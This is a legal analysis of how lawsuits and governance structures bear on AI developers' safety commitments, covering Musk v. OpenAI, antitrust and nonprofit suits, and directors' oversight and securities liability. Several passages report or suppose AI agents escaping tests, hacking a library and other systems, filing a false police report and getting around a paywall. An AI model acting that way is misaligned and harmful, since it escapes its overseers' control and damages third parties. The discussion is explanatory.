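In work outside AI, the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita and Lucian Bebchuk argued in 2020 that directors who are free to protect employees, customers and the public will seldom do so at stockholders' expense, because the directors themselves still have incentives to raise the share price. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, an interview on Lawfare's podcast, Frazier (2026) asked Tallarita what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts with profit. Anthropic's trust answers part of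 his earlier objection, since most directors depend on the trustees rather than investors for their seats, but any directors who own stock would still gain from a higher share price.

Mowshowitz doubts that the trust will matter much for now. He expects the founders to largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and he calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." None of the four trustees became known for AI safety research, which supports his view. However, their main job is to choose directors, and people who have run large institutions may be good at that. They would need expert help to decide whether to approve a Risk Report.

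Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, worry instead that a trust could use its power badly. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let independent directors override it on the ice cream maker's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided not to renew the license of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost at least $20 billion in market value over the following months, though the dispute may not explain the whole loss. Unilever then gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel, which the directors had tried to prevent.

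Fried and Reiter thought Anthropic's design was safer because a supermajority of its investors could terminate the trust. In June, before the listing, Fried said in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) that this power "puts a constraint on the guardians, because they don't want to be thrown out." The founders now hold 50.1% of the general vote, so public investors could hardly form a supermajority without them. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, the trustees have more reason to worry about losing the staff's support than about upsetting public investors.

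That shift brings back a concern from the amoral drift chapter of the Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, which is about employees who hold valuable stock. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to get their way in 2023, whereas Anthropic's staff have a class of voting stock. Many presumably also own shares that a long delay would make less valuable. They may care more about safety than the chapter assumes, since many joined because of it, but so far no dispute between the trust and management has publicly tested this.

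## Lawsuits brought by founders, customers and campaign groups

Stockholders do not seem to have sued over a costly safety decision so far, but other plaintiffs have sued AI developers over their missions and the pace of their work. A co-founder relied on charity law, subscribers on antitrust law, and nonprofits on a California consumer statute. None of these laws depends on a director's duty to stockholders, so the plaintiffs avoided most of the obstacles to a derivative suit, though they faced different ones.

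### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He left its board in 2018. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman in federal court in California, and later added Microsoft as a defendant. He accused them of using a charity's money to build a business worth $800 billion.

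His complaint contained 26 claims by November 2024. Fortune (2026) reported that he dropped his fraud claims just before the trial and took only two claims to the jury, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient accepts it on those terms. A recipient who uses the property for something else breaches the trust. Unjust enrichment is a claim that someone has kept a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else.

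A donor's claim depends heavily on the terms of the gift. Suppose a donor gives an AI nonprofit $10 million with a letter saying the money is only for safety research. If the nonprofit accepts the gift and then spends it on a sales team, the donor has a good claim. If the donor instead wires the money after a dinner conversation about the dangers of AI, with no letter, the nonprofit can probably spend it on anything within its stated purposes.

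Musk's case fell somewhere in between. He relied heavily on what Altman and Brockman had told him when they were setting up OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations came with no conditions, according to The Decoder (2026), and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

Some of Musk's best evidence came from Brockman's private journal. In one entry, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, Brockman wrote that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." In another, he called it "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and was selling the Picassos.

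Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports a different account from Altman and Brockman, who said Musk had demanded control of OpenAI, stopped funding it when they refused, and tried to fold it into Tesla. If they were right, Musk objected less to a for-profit OpenAI than to one he did not run, which makes it harder to believe that he gave the money on condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit.

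Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* describes Musk's request that the court undo the for-profit structure and remove Altman from OpenAI's board. Musk also sought an enormous payment to charity. His damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what he gave. Goldman (2026) gives a larger figure, $150 billion, in the title *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

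### An advisory jury and a missed deadline

In American federal courts, plaintiffs usually have a right to a jury if they seek ordinary damages, but not if they seek equitable remedies, such as an order to give up profits or restructure a company. In equitable cases, the judge can still seat an advisory jury, but its verdict is not binding.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers did this in Musk's case. She also split the trial into liability and remedies phases and kept the main financial questions for herself, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*. Musk's decision to drop his fraud claims probably mattered here, because a claim for fraud damages would normally entitle the parties to a binding jury verdict.

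The trial lasted three weeks. On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers accepted their finding that day.

Musk had three years to bring the charitable-trust claim. Because he sued on August 5, 2024, he needed to show that the breach happened after August 5, 2021, or that he could not reasonably have known about it before then. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had created its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its limits on investors' profits.

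Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to dismiss the case as untimely, because the two sides disputed the facts. The jurors resolved that dispute on the first question of the verdict form, so they never decided whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had breached it.

They also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped with any breach. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that they did not consider OpenAI's "unclean hands" defense, which alleged that Musk had himself behaved badly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business. Wazzan had been testifying about remedies for an hour when the clerk interrupted to announce the verdict.

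Musk dismissed the result as a question of "WHEN they did it." OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision substantive and said Musk had saved his claims to use against a competitor. Musk is right that the verdict does not show OpenAI treated its donors properly. But the deadline still mattered here, because investors had put billions of dollars into OpenAI while he waited to sue, and a court could not have undone the structure without hurting them.

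### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle, because the date he learned of the alleged breach is a question of fact and she saw substantial evidence for the jury's answer. Appeals courts overturn a trial judge's factual findings only when they are clearly wrong. Musk would have a better chance if he could show that the court applied the wrong legal rule about when the three years began.

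The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled as of early December. Several of Musk's claims were still unresolved after the trial, and a party usually cannot appeal until the court has decided every claim, unless the judge enters a separate judgment on some of them.

The main claims are antitrust claims about OpenAI's alliance with Microsoft. On July 1, Judge Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate them (MLex, *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI*, 2026). Nine days later, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) reported that Musk had won an order that could lead the court to consider the claims.

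They doubted the claims would get far. Swift (2026) noted after the verdict that Gonzalez Rogers had concluded from the trial that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry."

### What donors and founders can still claim

Being a founder does not by itself give anyone a right to sue. In California, a nonprofit's own directors and officers, the attorney general, and anyone the attorney general authorizes are among those who can generally sue over a breach of charitable trust. Musk had left OpenAI's board six years before he sued, so he relied on his donations as the basis for his right to sue.

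Courts traditionally did not let donors sue to enforce the conditions of a gift, but California law is more permissive. In *L.B. Research and Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a state appeals court let a donor that had given $1 million for a medical professorship sue over the gift's conditions. Gonzalez Rogers must have accepted that Musk also had standing, since she let his claims go to trial. Her view may encourage other donors to sue, but it does not bind other judges.

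A donor who cared about AI safety could put more in writing than Musk did. They might give a nonprofit $10 million on the condition that it not release any model that fails a specified test, and that it return the money if it does. If the nonprofit accepted those terms and then broke them, the donor would have a much stronger claim than Musk had, as long as they sued promptly.

Few people will ever be in this position. The leading developers now raise money mainly by selling stock, and buying stock is an investment rather than a charitable gift. The OpenAI Foundation is the only charity that controls a leading developer's business. A donor to an outside research group might be able to protect their own grant, but could not use it to control what Anthropic or Google releases.

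State attorneys general have more time to sue than donors do. A California statute gives the attorney general ten years to bring claims over the misuse of charitable assets, so the verdict against Musk does not prevent the state from suing on similar grounds. But California would have to explain why it agreed in 2025 not to object to OpenAI's restructuring.

OpenAI won, but the case took 21 months to reach a verdict, and the company's president had to answer questions in public about his private journal. The journalist Jeremy Kahn, whom Goldman quotes, had long assumed that "the lawsuit itself was the whole point" for Musk. The American Bazaar notes that the verdict removed the threat of a forced restructuring before OpenAI's planned public offering.

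It is hard to say whether a victory for Musk would have made AI development safer. He wanted to return power to the nonprofit, which might have made OpenAI more cautious. But he also owned xAI, a competitor that would have gained from OpenAI's difficulties.

### The investors who considered suing in 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board nearly faced the kind of suit that worries cautious boards after it fired Altman on November 17, 2023. Reuters reported three days later that some investors were studying their options with lawyers. They feared losing hundreds of millions of dollars if the company collapsed. No investor seems to have sued, and Altman was back within days.

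The directors had said Altman was "not consistently candid" with them, so the dismissal was not clearly a safety decision. Still, a board with a public mission had made a decision that threatened to cost investors a great deal of money.

The investors had little to claim because they owned interests in a limited liability company, or LLC, which the nonprofit controlled. Delaware lets an LLC's operating agreement reduce or eliminate its managers' fiduciary duties. If it eliminates them, investors have only their contract and an implied promise of good faith and fair dealing, which fills gaps in the contract but cannot contradict it.

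OpenAI's agreement put the mission first. It also warned investors that the company might never make a profit and that they would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation." The directors who fired Altman sat on the nonprofit's board, where investors had no vote.

Suppose an investor had paid $100 million for a stake that fell to $40 million when the staff left. To recover the $60 million, the investor would have had to show that the dismissal broke a promise in the agreement, such as a promise to keep Altman as chief executive. An expectation of making money would not have been enough.

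OpenAI's investors are in a somewhat better legal position today because they own stock in a corporation, whose charter cannot waive its directors' duty of loyalty. An investor who objected to a dismissal like Sam Altman's in 2023 could sue the directors for disloyalty or bad faith. The suit would probably still fail, since a board has wide discretion to replace a chief executive.

### The antitrust suit over a joint slowdown

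A developer that worries about losing customers during a delay may want its rivals to delay too. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day.

Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business that makes Grok. They want to represent subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies unlawfully agreed to slow down and that this would make the subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

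The plaintiffs believe the coordination began before the essay. They cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI developers mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort. The plaintiffs see this as an early step toward a deal, though people planning a secret cartel probably wouldn't ask for the government's help.

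Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. ProMarket warned that a safety coalition of leading AI companies could violate it, even if the members meant well. The section applies only when separate companies act together, so it does not cover a company that decides on its own to delay a model.

In the release-delay example, the board can therefore decide on its own to postpone its model by 90 days without breaking section 1. But if it first calls two rivals, and all three promise to hold back similar models until the repair is finished, customers have no alternative and no company risks losing sales to the other two. A court could see this as an agreement to limit supply, even if all three boards honestly feared the models.

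The plaintiffs accept this distinction. They object to what they call "collective restraint," not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also argued on safety grounds that AI "could kill us all" if self-serving private agreements control how companies manage its risks.

Companies cannot easily defend an agreement of this kind by saying that competition is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to bid against each other on price. They argued that low bids would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defense because Congress had chosen competition, and the engineers could not replace that policy with their own.

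AI developers could try to distinguish their case by saying they wanted better safety testing, not higher prices. That argument would work better for a shared test than for a shared release schedule. Industries often agree on technical standards that make products safer, and companies that use the same test can still compete to pass it first. But if companies agree on how fast to improve their models, they limit competition over the quality customers pay for.

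The four companies did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about the suit. No ruling seems to have been reported as of early December, but some of the likely defenses are clear from what the executives said in September.

Amodei had written that the government should at least enable these discussions by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." His lawyers could argue that he was proposing a policy and asking for permission, and antitrust law generally protects joint efforts to influence the government. The plaintiffs could answer that he knew the discussions were legally risky.

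Altman's response was less cautious. He welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work." The plaintiffs might cite this as proof that the companies meant to go ahead anyway. But Altman could just as easily have meant that OpenAI would improve its own safety practices, which would not require an agreement with anyone.

The plaintiffs' biggest problem may be proving an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), federal courts have required antitrust plaintiffs to describe facts that plausibly suggest one, and similar conduct alone is not enough. Four executives praising the same essay shows only a shared opinion. A private message setting a date or a limit on training would be far stronger evidence. The plaintiffs also sued so soon after the essay that they had little time to receive a worse product.

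If plaintiffs overcame these problems, the companies could owe a lot, because a successful plaintiff under federal antitrust law recovers three times the loss. Suppose 10 million subscribers each pay $20 a month, and a court finds that a slowdown made the service worth 5% less for three months. The subscribers would have lost $30 million, and the companies would owe $90 million. Unlike damages in a derivative suit, this money would go to the plaintiffs.

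An antitrust exemption from Congress would largely solve the problem, but it would be hard to pass. President Trump rejected the executives' call for regulation. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said at a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition.

### The nonprofits' suit

On November 12, 2026, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses in San Francisco Superior Court. They want the court to block the companies' development of AI models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

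They allege that AI agents have already broken the law without human direction. Besides the July attack by OpenAI's escaped agents, they describe an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. They also say that an AI agent got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. They argue that the companies cannot reliably control these systems and that the danger will grow as the models improve.

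Much of their other evidence comes from the defendants. They quote Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly," and Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon." They also quote the warning about uninsurable catastrophes in Anthropic's prospectus. That disclosure protects the company against stockholder lawsuits, but it also helps people who want a judge to stop the company's work.

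The nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff can use it to challenge a practice that violates another statute, such as one against computer hacking. Private plaintiffs can get an injunction or their money back but not damages. The nonprofits have asked only for an injunction.

The nonprofits first have to show that they have standing to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have needed to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission. The nonprofits would need to show that they spent resources responding to the companies'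 conduct, not counting those spent preparing the lawsuit.

The remedy may be a greater obstacle. An order not to train new models is easier to write than an order to release one, because the judge does not have to design a launch. But the judge would still have to decide which models the order covers and what evidence of safety would be enough to lift it. California courts can decline to apply this law when a case would require them to decide complicated questions of economic policy, and the companies will surely argue that only the legislature should impose a freeze on frontier AI.

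A narrower order seems more plausible. For example, a judge could require a developer to keep its agents off the internet during certain tests, which would address the alleged attacks without stopping the industry. The nonprofits might reject that as too little, because they argue that the companies cannot control their models at all.

An injunction would protect cautious directors from stockholder lawsuits, just as a statute requiring a delay would. Unlike California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI under the same law, the nonprofits cannot seek civil penalties. Their case appears to be at an early stage.

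### How the claims compare

| Who sued or considered suing | Legal theory | Direction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, against OpenAI and Microsoft | Breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment | Toward the nonprofit's mission, and possibly more restraint | Lost because he sued too late; said he would appeal |
| OpenAI investors, over Altman's dismissal | Never set out in a complaint | Against a costly decision by a mission-driven board | No suit appears to have followed |
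| Four subscribers, against four developers | An illegal agreement between competitors | Less joint restraint; no objection to a company slowing down alone | No reported ruling |
| Four nonprofits, against five developers | Unfair competition under California law | Much more restraint | At an early stage |

A developer that decides on its own to delay a failed model faces little risk under the legal theories in the three suits. The delay would not misuse a donor's money or involve an agreement with a rival, and the nonprofits would welcome it. Releasing the model could strengthen the nonprofits' case, especially if the model attacks someone's computers.

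The plaintiffs also differ in what they can gain. Musk stood to gain as a competitor even though any payment would have gone to charity. The subscribers could receive money themselves, which gives lawyers a reason to bring more cases like theirs. The nonprofits can win only a change in the companies' behavior, so a settlement payment would be less likely to satisfy them.

The two pending fiduciary suits concern Alphabet's response to AI warnings and Musk's founding of xAI. The plaintiffs in these suits do not accuse a board of giving up revenue to make AI safer.

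The antitrust suit may still discourage some safety commitments. An agreement with rivals to pause would address Anthropic's worry about pausing alone, but the companies' customers can sue over it unless the government requires or permits it.

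## Liability for breaking or misdescribing a safety commitment

Suppose the board in the release-delay example ships the model on schedule despite the failed test. A month later someone uses the model to attack a chain of hospitals, and the developer pays fines, settles lawsuits and loses customers. Its stockholders can then accuse the directors of breaching their duty of loyalty by ignoring the danger, the same duty that other stockholders might invoke against a delay.

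### How an oversight claim works

Lawyers call this an oversight claim, or a Caremark claim, after a 1996 case about the health care company Caremark. Its employees had allegedly broken a federal law against paying for referrals of Medicare and Medicaid patients, and stockholders said the directors should have known. The judge accepted that directors may generally trust their employees, but said a board must still try to ensure that it receives timely information about whether the company is obeying the law.

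Holland (2006), writing for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Stone v. Ritter*, set out two ways to prove the claim:

- The directors made no attempt to set up a system for reporting problems to them.
- They set up a system but consciously failed to monitor it. Plaintiffs usually try to prove this with "red flags," which are warnings that the directors saw and ignored.

Either way, the plaintiff must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Gross carelessness is not enough. If the plaintiff succeeds, an exculpation clause will not protect the directors.

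The plaintiffs in *Stone* lost because the directors had made an honest attempt to have a reporting system, even though it failed. AmSouth, an Alabama bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after employees failed to report suspicious transactions tied to a Ponzi scheme. But a compliance officer reported to the board every year, and a board committee reviewed the bank's reporting program every quarter.

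### Ice cream and airplanes

Plaintiffs have done better when a company's main product killed people. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) was a suit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. Blue Bell recalled all its products, closed its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce.

According to the complaint, the company had five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014, but none appeared in the board's minutes. No committee was responsible for food safety, and managers had no instructions to report on it. Before the recall, the directors seem to have heard about food safety only once, when an executive told them that a sanitation audit had gone well.

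The directors replied that Blue Bell had safety manuals and that regulators inspected its plants. Strine thought the manuals and inspections reflected the work of managers and did not show that the board was overseeing safety. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made essentially one product, so the directors had to at least try to monitor it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed.

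Boeing's stockholders sued after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, found that the stockholders had adequately alleged both kinds of oversight failure. According to the D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), the board allegedly lacked an oversight system before the first crash and ignored warnings between the two crashes. No board committee had airplane safety in its charter, and the audit committee, which handled risk in general, had allegedly never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX.

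Two months later, the two sides agreed to settle for $237.5 million, which went to Boeing. The company also created a board committee on aerospace safety, promised to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separated the roles of chief executive and chair. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith.

### Boeing's second suit

In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet because workers had removed four bolts during a repair and not put them back. Eight people suffered minor injuries. Stockholders sued again, and in August 2026 the same judge dismissed the case.

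The reforms from the first suit helped the directors win the second. Zurn (2026) noted in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* that the board now discussed airplane safety at every meeting and that its safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The plaintiffs had filled 95 pages of their complaint with reports to the board and called nearly all of those reports red flags.

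Zurn held that a red flag must warn directors that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm. Many of the reports described ordinary business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce and faulty parts from suppliers. Others concerned problems unrelated to the missing bolts.

Zurn's treatment of false certifications shows how much discretion directors have. The board learned from reports in 2022 and 2023 that workers were still wrongly marking manufacturing steps as finished, and that new training and tools had not yet made much difference. Zurn did not consider this a red flag, because managers were investigating the cause and trying to fix the problem.

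The plaintiffs also argued that the board had approved production targets Boeing could not meet safely. They compared the case to that of Massey Energy, a coal company whose chief executive had allegedly ignored mine safety laws to save money. But they did not claim that Boeing's targets were illegal, and Boeing had sometimes postponed production increases because of defects. Zurn treated the targets as business decisions.

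### Failed tests and escaped agents

For a company that mainly sells AI models, model safety is arguably as central as food safety was to Blue Bell. Suppose a developer has no board committee on safety, and two years of minutes cover revenue and launch dates but not testing, though managers know that three models have failed. A stockholder would have a good case, and the 2025 limits on access to emails would hardly matter, since the best evidence would be the absence of testing from the minutes.

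The leading developers are unlikely to be this careless, and both Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation have board committees on safety. OpenAI's committee belongs to the nonprofit, not to the company it oversees, but the two boards largely overlap, so a plaintiff's objection on that ground looks weak.

A plaintiff suing one of these companies would therefore need to show that the board ignored a warning. Suppose a developer's AI agents escape from a test in March and break into another company's computers. In April the directors read in a report that weak containment caused the escape and that the agents will escape again. They ask no questions and approve a larger test. In June the agents escape again and shut down a hospital's network.

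This would be a strong oversight claim because the directors received a warning that described the same kind of harm and concerned conduct that may have been illegal. But the claim would probably fail if the directors had responded in April by ordering new controls and monthly reports, even if the controls did not work.

Staff had noticed signs of trouble before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but a warning that only employees saw would not be a red flag for the directors. The directors now know about the attack, so a second escape of the same kind would be harder for them to defend.

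A failed test is weaker evidence than an escaped agent because, even if the test shows that a model can help criminals attack computer networks, selling that model may still be legal. In a 2022 case about the hacking of the software company SolarWinds, a Delaware judge held that how much a company spends to prevent outsiders from committing crimes against it is a business judgment, unless a law requires more. He knew of no Delaware case that had imposed oversight liability only for failing to monitor business risk, though he could imagine an extreme case that would.

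Blue Bell and Boeing also worked under detailed safety rules and regular inspections. An AI developer's board could more easily say that experts disagreed about what a test result meant. If the directors heard both sides and decided that extra monitoring was enough, a court would be very unlikely to call that bad faith.

PBC status should make little difference here. Directors who ignored a report did not make the informed decision that the PBC safe harbor requires, and knowingly ignoring illegal conduct is different from failing to balance. The plaintiff would probably not need to own $2 million of stock either, because the suit would not be about balancing.

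### When a statute requires the company to keep its promise

If a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty, directors lose much of their freedom over business risk. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, largely turns safety promises into legal duties for companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it.

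The law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In the release-delay example, releasing the model that failed its test would be illegal if the test addressed such a risk and the developer's framework required a delay. But the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. A company might well decide to pay $1 million rather than give up $3 billion in revenue.

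Its directors would risk personal liability by making that choice. *Stone* repeats an earlier ruling that a director who intends to break the law acts in bad faith. If the directors knew that the release violated SB 53, neither the business judgment rule nor the exculpation clause would protect them. A later report that the company was not following its framework would be a much stronger red flag, because it would also be a warning about illegal conduct.

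Stockholders would still have to show that the company was worse off. If it paid $1 million and earned $330 million, the directors would argue that it made money overall, though a judge might refuse to count illegal profits in their favor. The directors' argument would be much weaker after an attack on hospitals.

Developers also write their own frameworks and can change them if they publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days. Such a change can matter a lot, as in 2026, when Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. If a framework says only that the company will consider a delay after a failed test, directors can consider the delay and reject it without breaking the law.

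The EU AI Act has a less direct effect. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but it does not require companies to keep every voluntary promise. Developers can show compliance by following an EU code of practice, and those that sign its safety chapter agree to adopt and follow a safety framework. Regulators could treat a departure from that framework as evidence that the company broke the Act.

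The fine can be much larger than California's, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $67 billion, four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, the maximum would be about $2 billion, roughly six times the profit at stake in the example. Neither law gives stockholders a new right to sue, but they could sue over the loss caused by a large fine.

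### The suit against Alphabet's board

On November 11, 2026, Alphabet stockholder Phil Rosen filed a derivative suit over the company's AI work. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* that Rosen accuses 13 directors and executives of letting Google train its models on pirated books, scraped images, copied music and recorded voices while telling investors about "responsible AI." According to Law360, the complaint says the result was a "tidal wave of litigation."

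The red flags in this case concern copyright and biometric data, not catastrophic risk. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026) explains that Rosen relies partly on earlier lawsuits against Google and an Illinois law that requires companies to give notice and get written consent before collecting voiceprints. These accounts of the complaint do not mention a failed safety test or an escaped agent.

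Rosen says the leaders adopted an unlawful strategy, which makes his case more like Massey than Blue Bell. But whether training on copyrighted work is illegal is still disputed, and Zurn's second Boeing ruling suggests that directors who honestly believed they were acting lawfully did not act in bad faith. Using pirated copies would be harder to defend than training on books the company had bought. Rosen would also have to disqualify at least five of Alphabet's ten directors, unless he first asked the board to sue.

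He links the alleged concealment to $169.6 billion that Alphabet spent buying back its shares. If hidden legal risks had inflated the price by 1%, the company would have overpaid by about $1.7 billion. He also wants the court to order better oversight of copyright and biometric compliance. Alphabet had not responded by late November.

Other plaintiffs have taken a similar approach. Bot Mutiny's *Oklahoma Law Enforcement Retirement System Sues Alphabet Directors* (2026) describes a suit over years of alleged privacy violations, and Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* covers one against Apple's leaders. These plaintiffs can cite an existing statute and, in some cases, fines or settlements the company has already paid. A stockholder worried about catastrophic AI risk has fewer laws to cite and, so far, fewer losses to claim.

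### What a company tells investors

A company can also be liable for describing its safety work inaccurately. Under the main federal rule against securities fraud, an investor must prove that the company made a material statement that was false or misleading, and that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was. The investor must also have relied on the statement and lost money because of it, though courts often presume reliance for listed stock.

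Suppose a developer says every model it sells has passed its cyberattack test, although its executives know the newest one failed. An investor buys 1,000 shares at $100. When a newspaper reveals the failure, the price falls to $90, and the investor can claim up to $10,000. If poor sales figures released the same day caused half of the fall, the claim shrinks to about $5,000.

A statement is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Morningstar's interview with PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes would help a plaintiff suing Anthropic on this point. Rolfes called safety "central to its brand" and told investors to look for disclosures about serious safety incidents.

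The wording matters a great deal, because courts usually dismiss claims about vague statements.

| What the developer says | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| "Safety guides everything we do." | Too vague for investors to rely on |
| "We will delay any model that fails this test." | Misleading if the company did not mean it at the time; a later change of mind is not enough |
| "This model passed the test before release." | False if the model failed |

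In 2017, a federal appeals court rejected a suit that Hewlett-Packard investors brought after the company's chief executive broke its ethics code, because the judges considered the code aspirational. A Texas court was more receptive to BP's investors, who had challenged specific statements about how far the company had rolled out a new safety system before the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill.

Investors who sued Boeing have had mixed results. Bloomberg Government's *Boeing Investors Gain Class Status in 737 MAX Safety Suit* reports that a judge let some claims proceed over statements about the plane's safety after the crashes. He later excluded certain statements because the market already knew the plane would not return to service that year. The judge in another case, the Northern District of Illinois' *College Retirement Equities Fund v. The Boeing Company* (2026), dismissed most of the claims,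 as A&O Shearman's *Northern District Of Illinois Narrows Securities Fraud Class Action* (2026) also reports.

*Boeing Loses Bid To Toss Investor Suit Over Blowout* (Foretek, 2024) reports that a Virginia judge refused to dismiss investors' fraud claims over the door plug and told Boeing it had a "real problem." She later let the investors sue as a class, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing MAX Safety Shareholder Class Narrowed, Certified by Judge* (2025). The suit was still pending when Zurn dismissed the oversight claims. Zurn explained that statements about oversight raise different questions from oversight itself. A board can therefore monitor safety well enough to defeat an oversight claim while the company still faces a suit over how it described that monitoring.

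The rules are stricter for a prospectus. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, people who bought stock in a public offering can sue over a material falsehood in the registration statement without proving intent. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's filing misdescribed its safety testing. If it had, and the stock had fallen from $83 to $75 when investors found out, buyers of the 1.127 billion shares in the offering could have claimed about $9 billion. The filing's warnings about catastrophe would not excuse a false statement about testing.

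A delay can also lead to a fraud claim. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Lawsuit Says Company Misled Investors About Gemini 3.5 Pro Launch* (2026) describes a proposed class action over statements by Alphabet chief executive Sundar Pichai in May and June that Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June. Bloomberg reported in July that the model was months behind schedule. The alleged reason for the delay was "disappointing training results," according to Law360's *Alphabet Hit With Investor Suit Over Gemini Release Lag*, so the case is not about safety.

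The same problem could arise in the release-delay example. If the developer had announced a June launch and its model failed the test in May, executives should stop repeating the June date. They would not need to publish every test result, but they could not tell investors the launch was on track when they knew it was not.

Rosen's complaint comes closer to a securities claim over AI safety statements, because he also accuses Alphabet's directors of misleading stockholders in the documents they received before voting. But the falsehoods he alleges are about training data and voice recordings.

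### Keeping the promise or breaking it

The two choices in the release-delay example expose the company and its directors to different claims.

| Source of exposure | The board delays the model | The board releases it despite the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Loss to the company | About $330 million in profit, some of which it may recover later | Little if nothing goes wrong; possibly billions after an accident |
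| Suit against the directors | Very likely to fail if they were informed and had no conflict | Also likely to fail if they honestly misjudged the risk; much stronger if they knowingly broke the law or ignored red flags |
| Securities fraud | Possible if executives kept repeating an old launch date | Possible if executives said the company had followed its policy |
| Government penalties | None for the delay itself | Possible under SB 53 or the EU AI Act |

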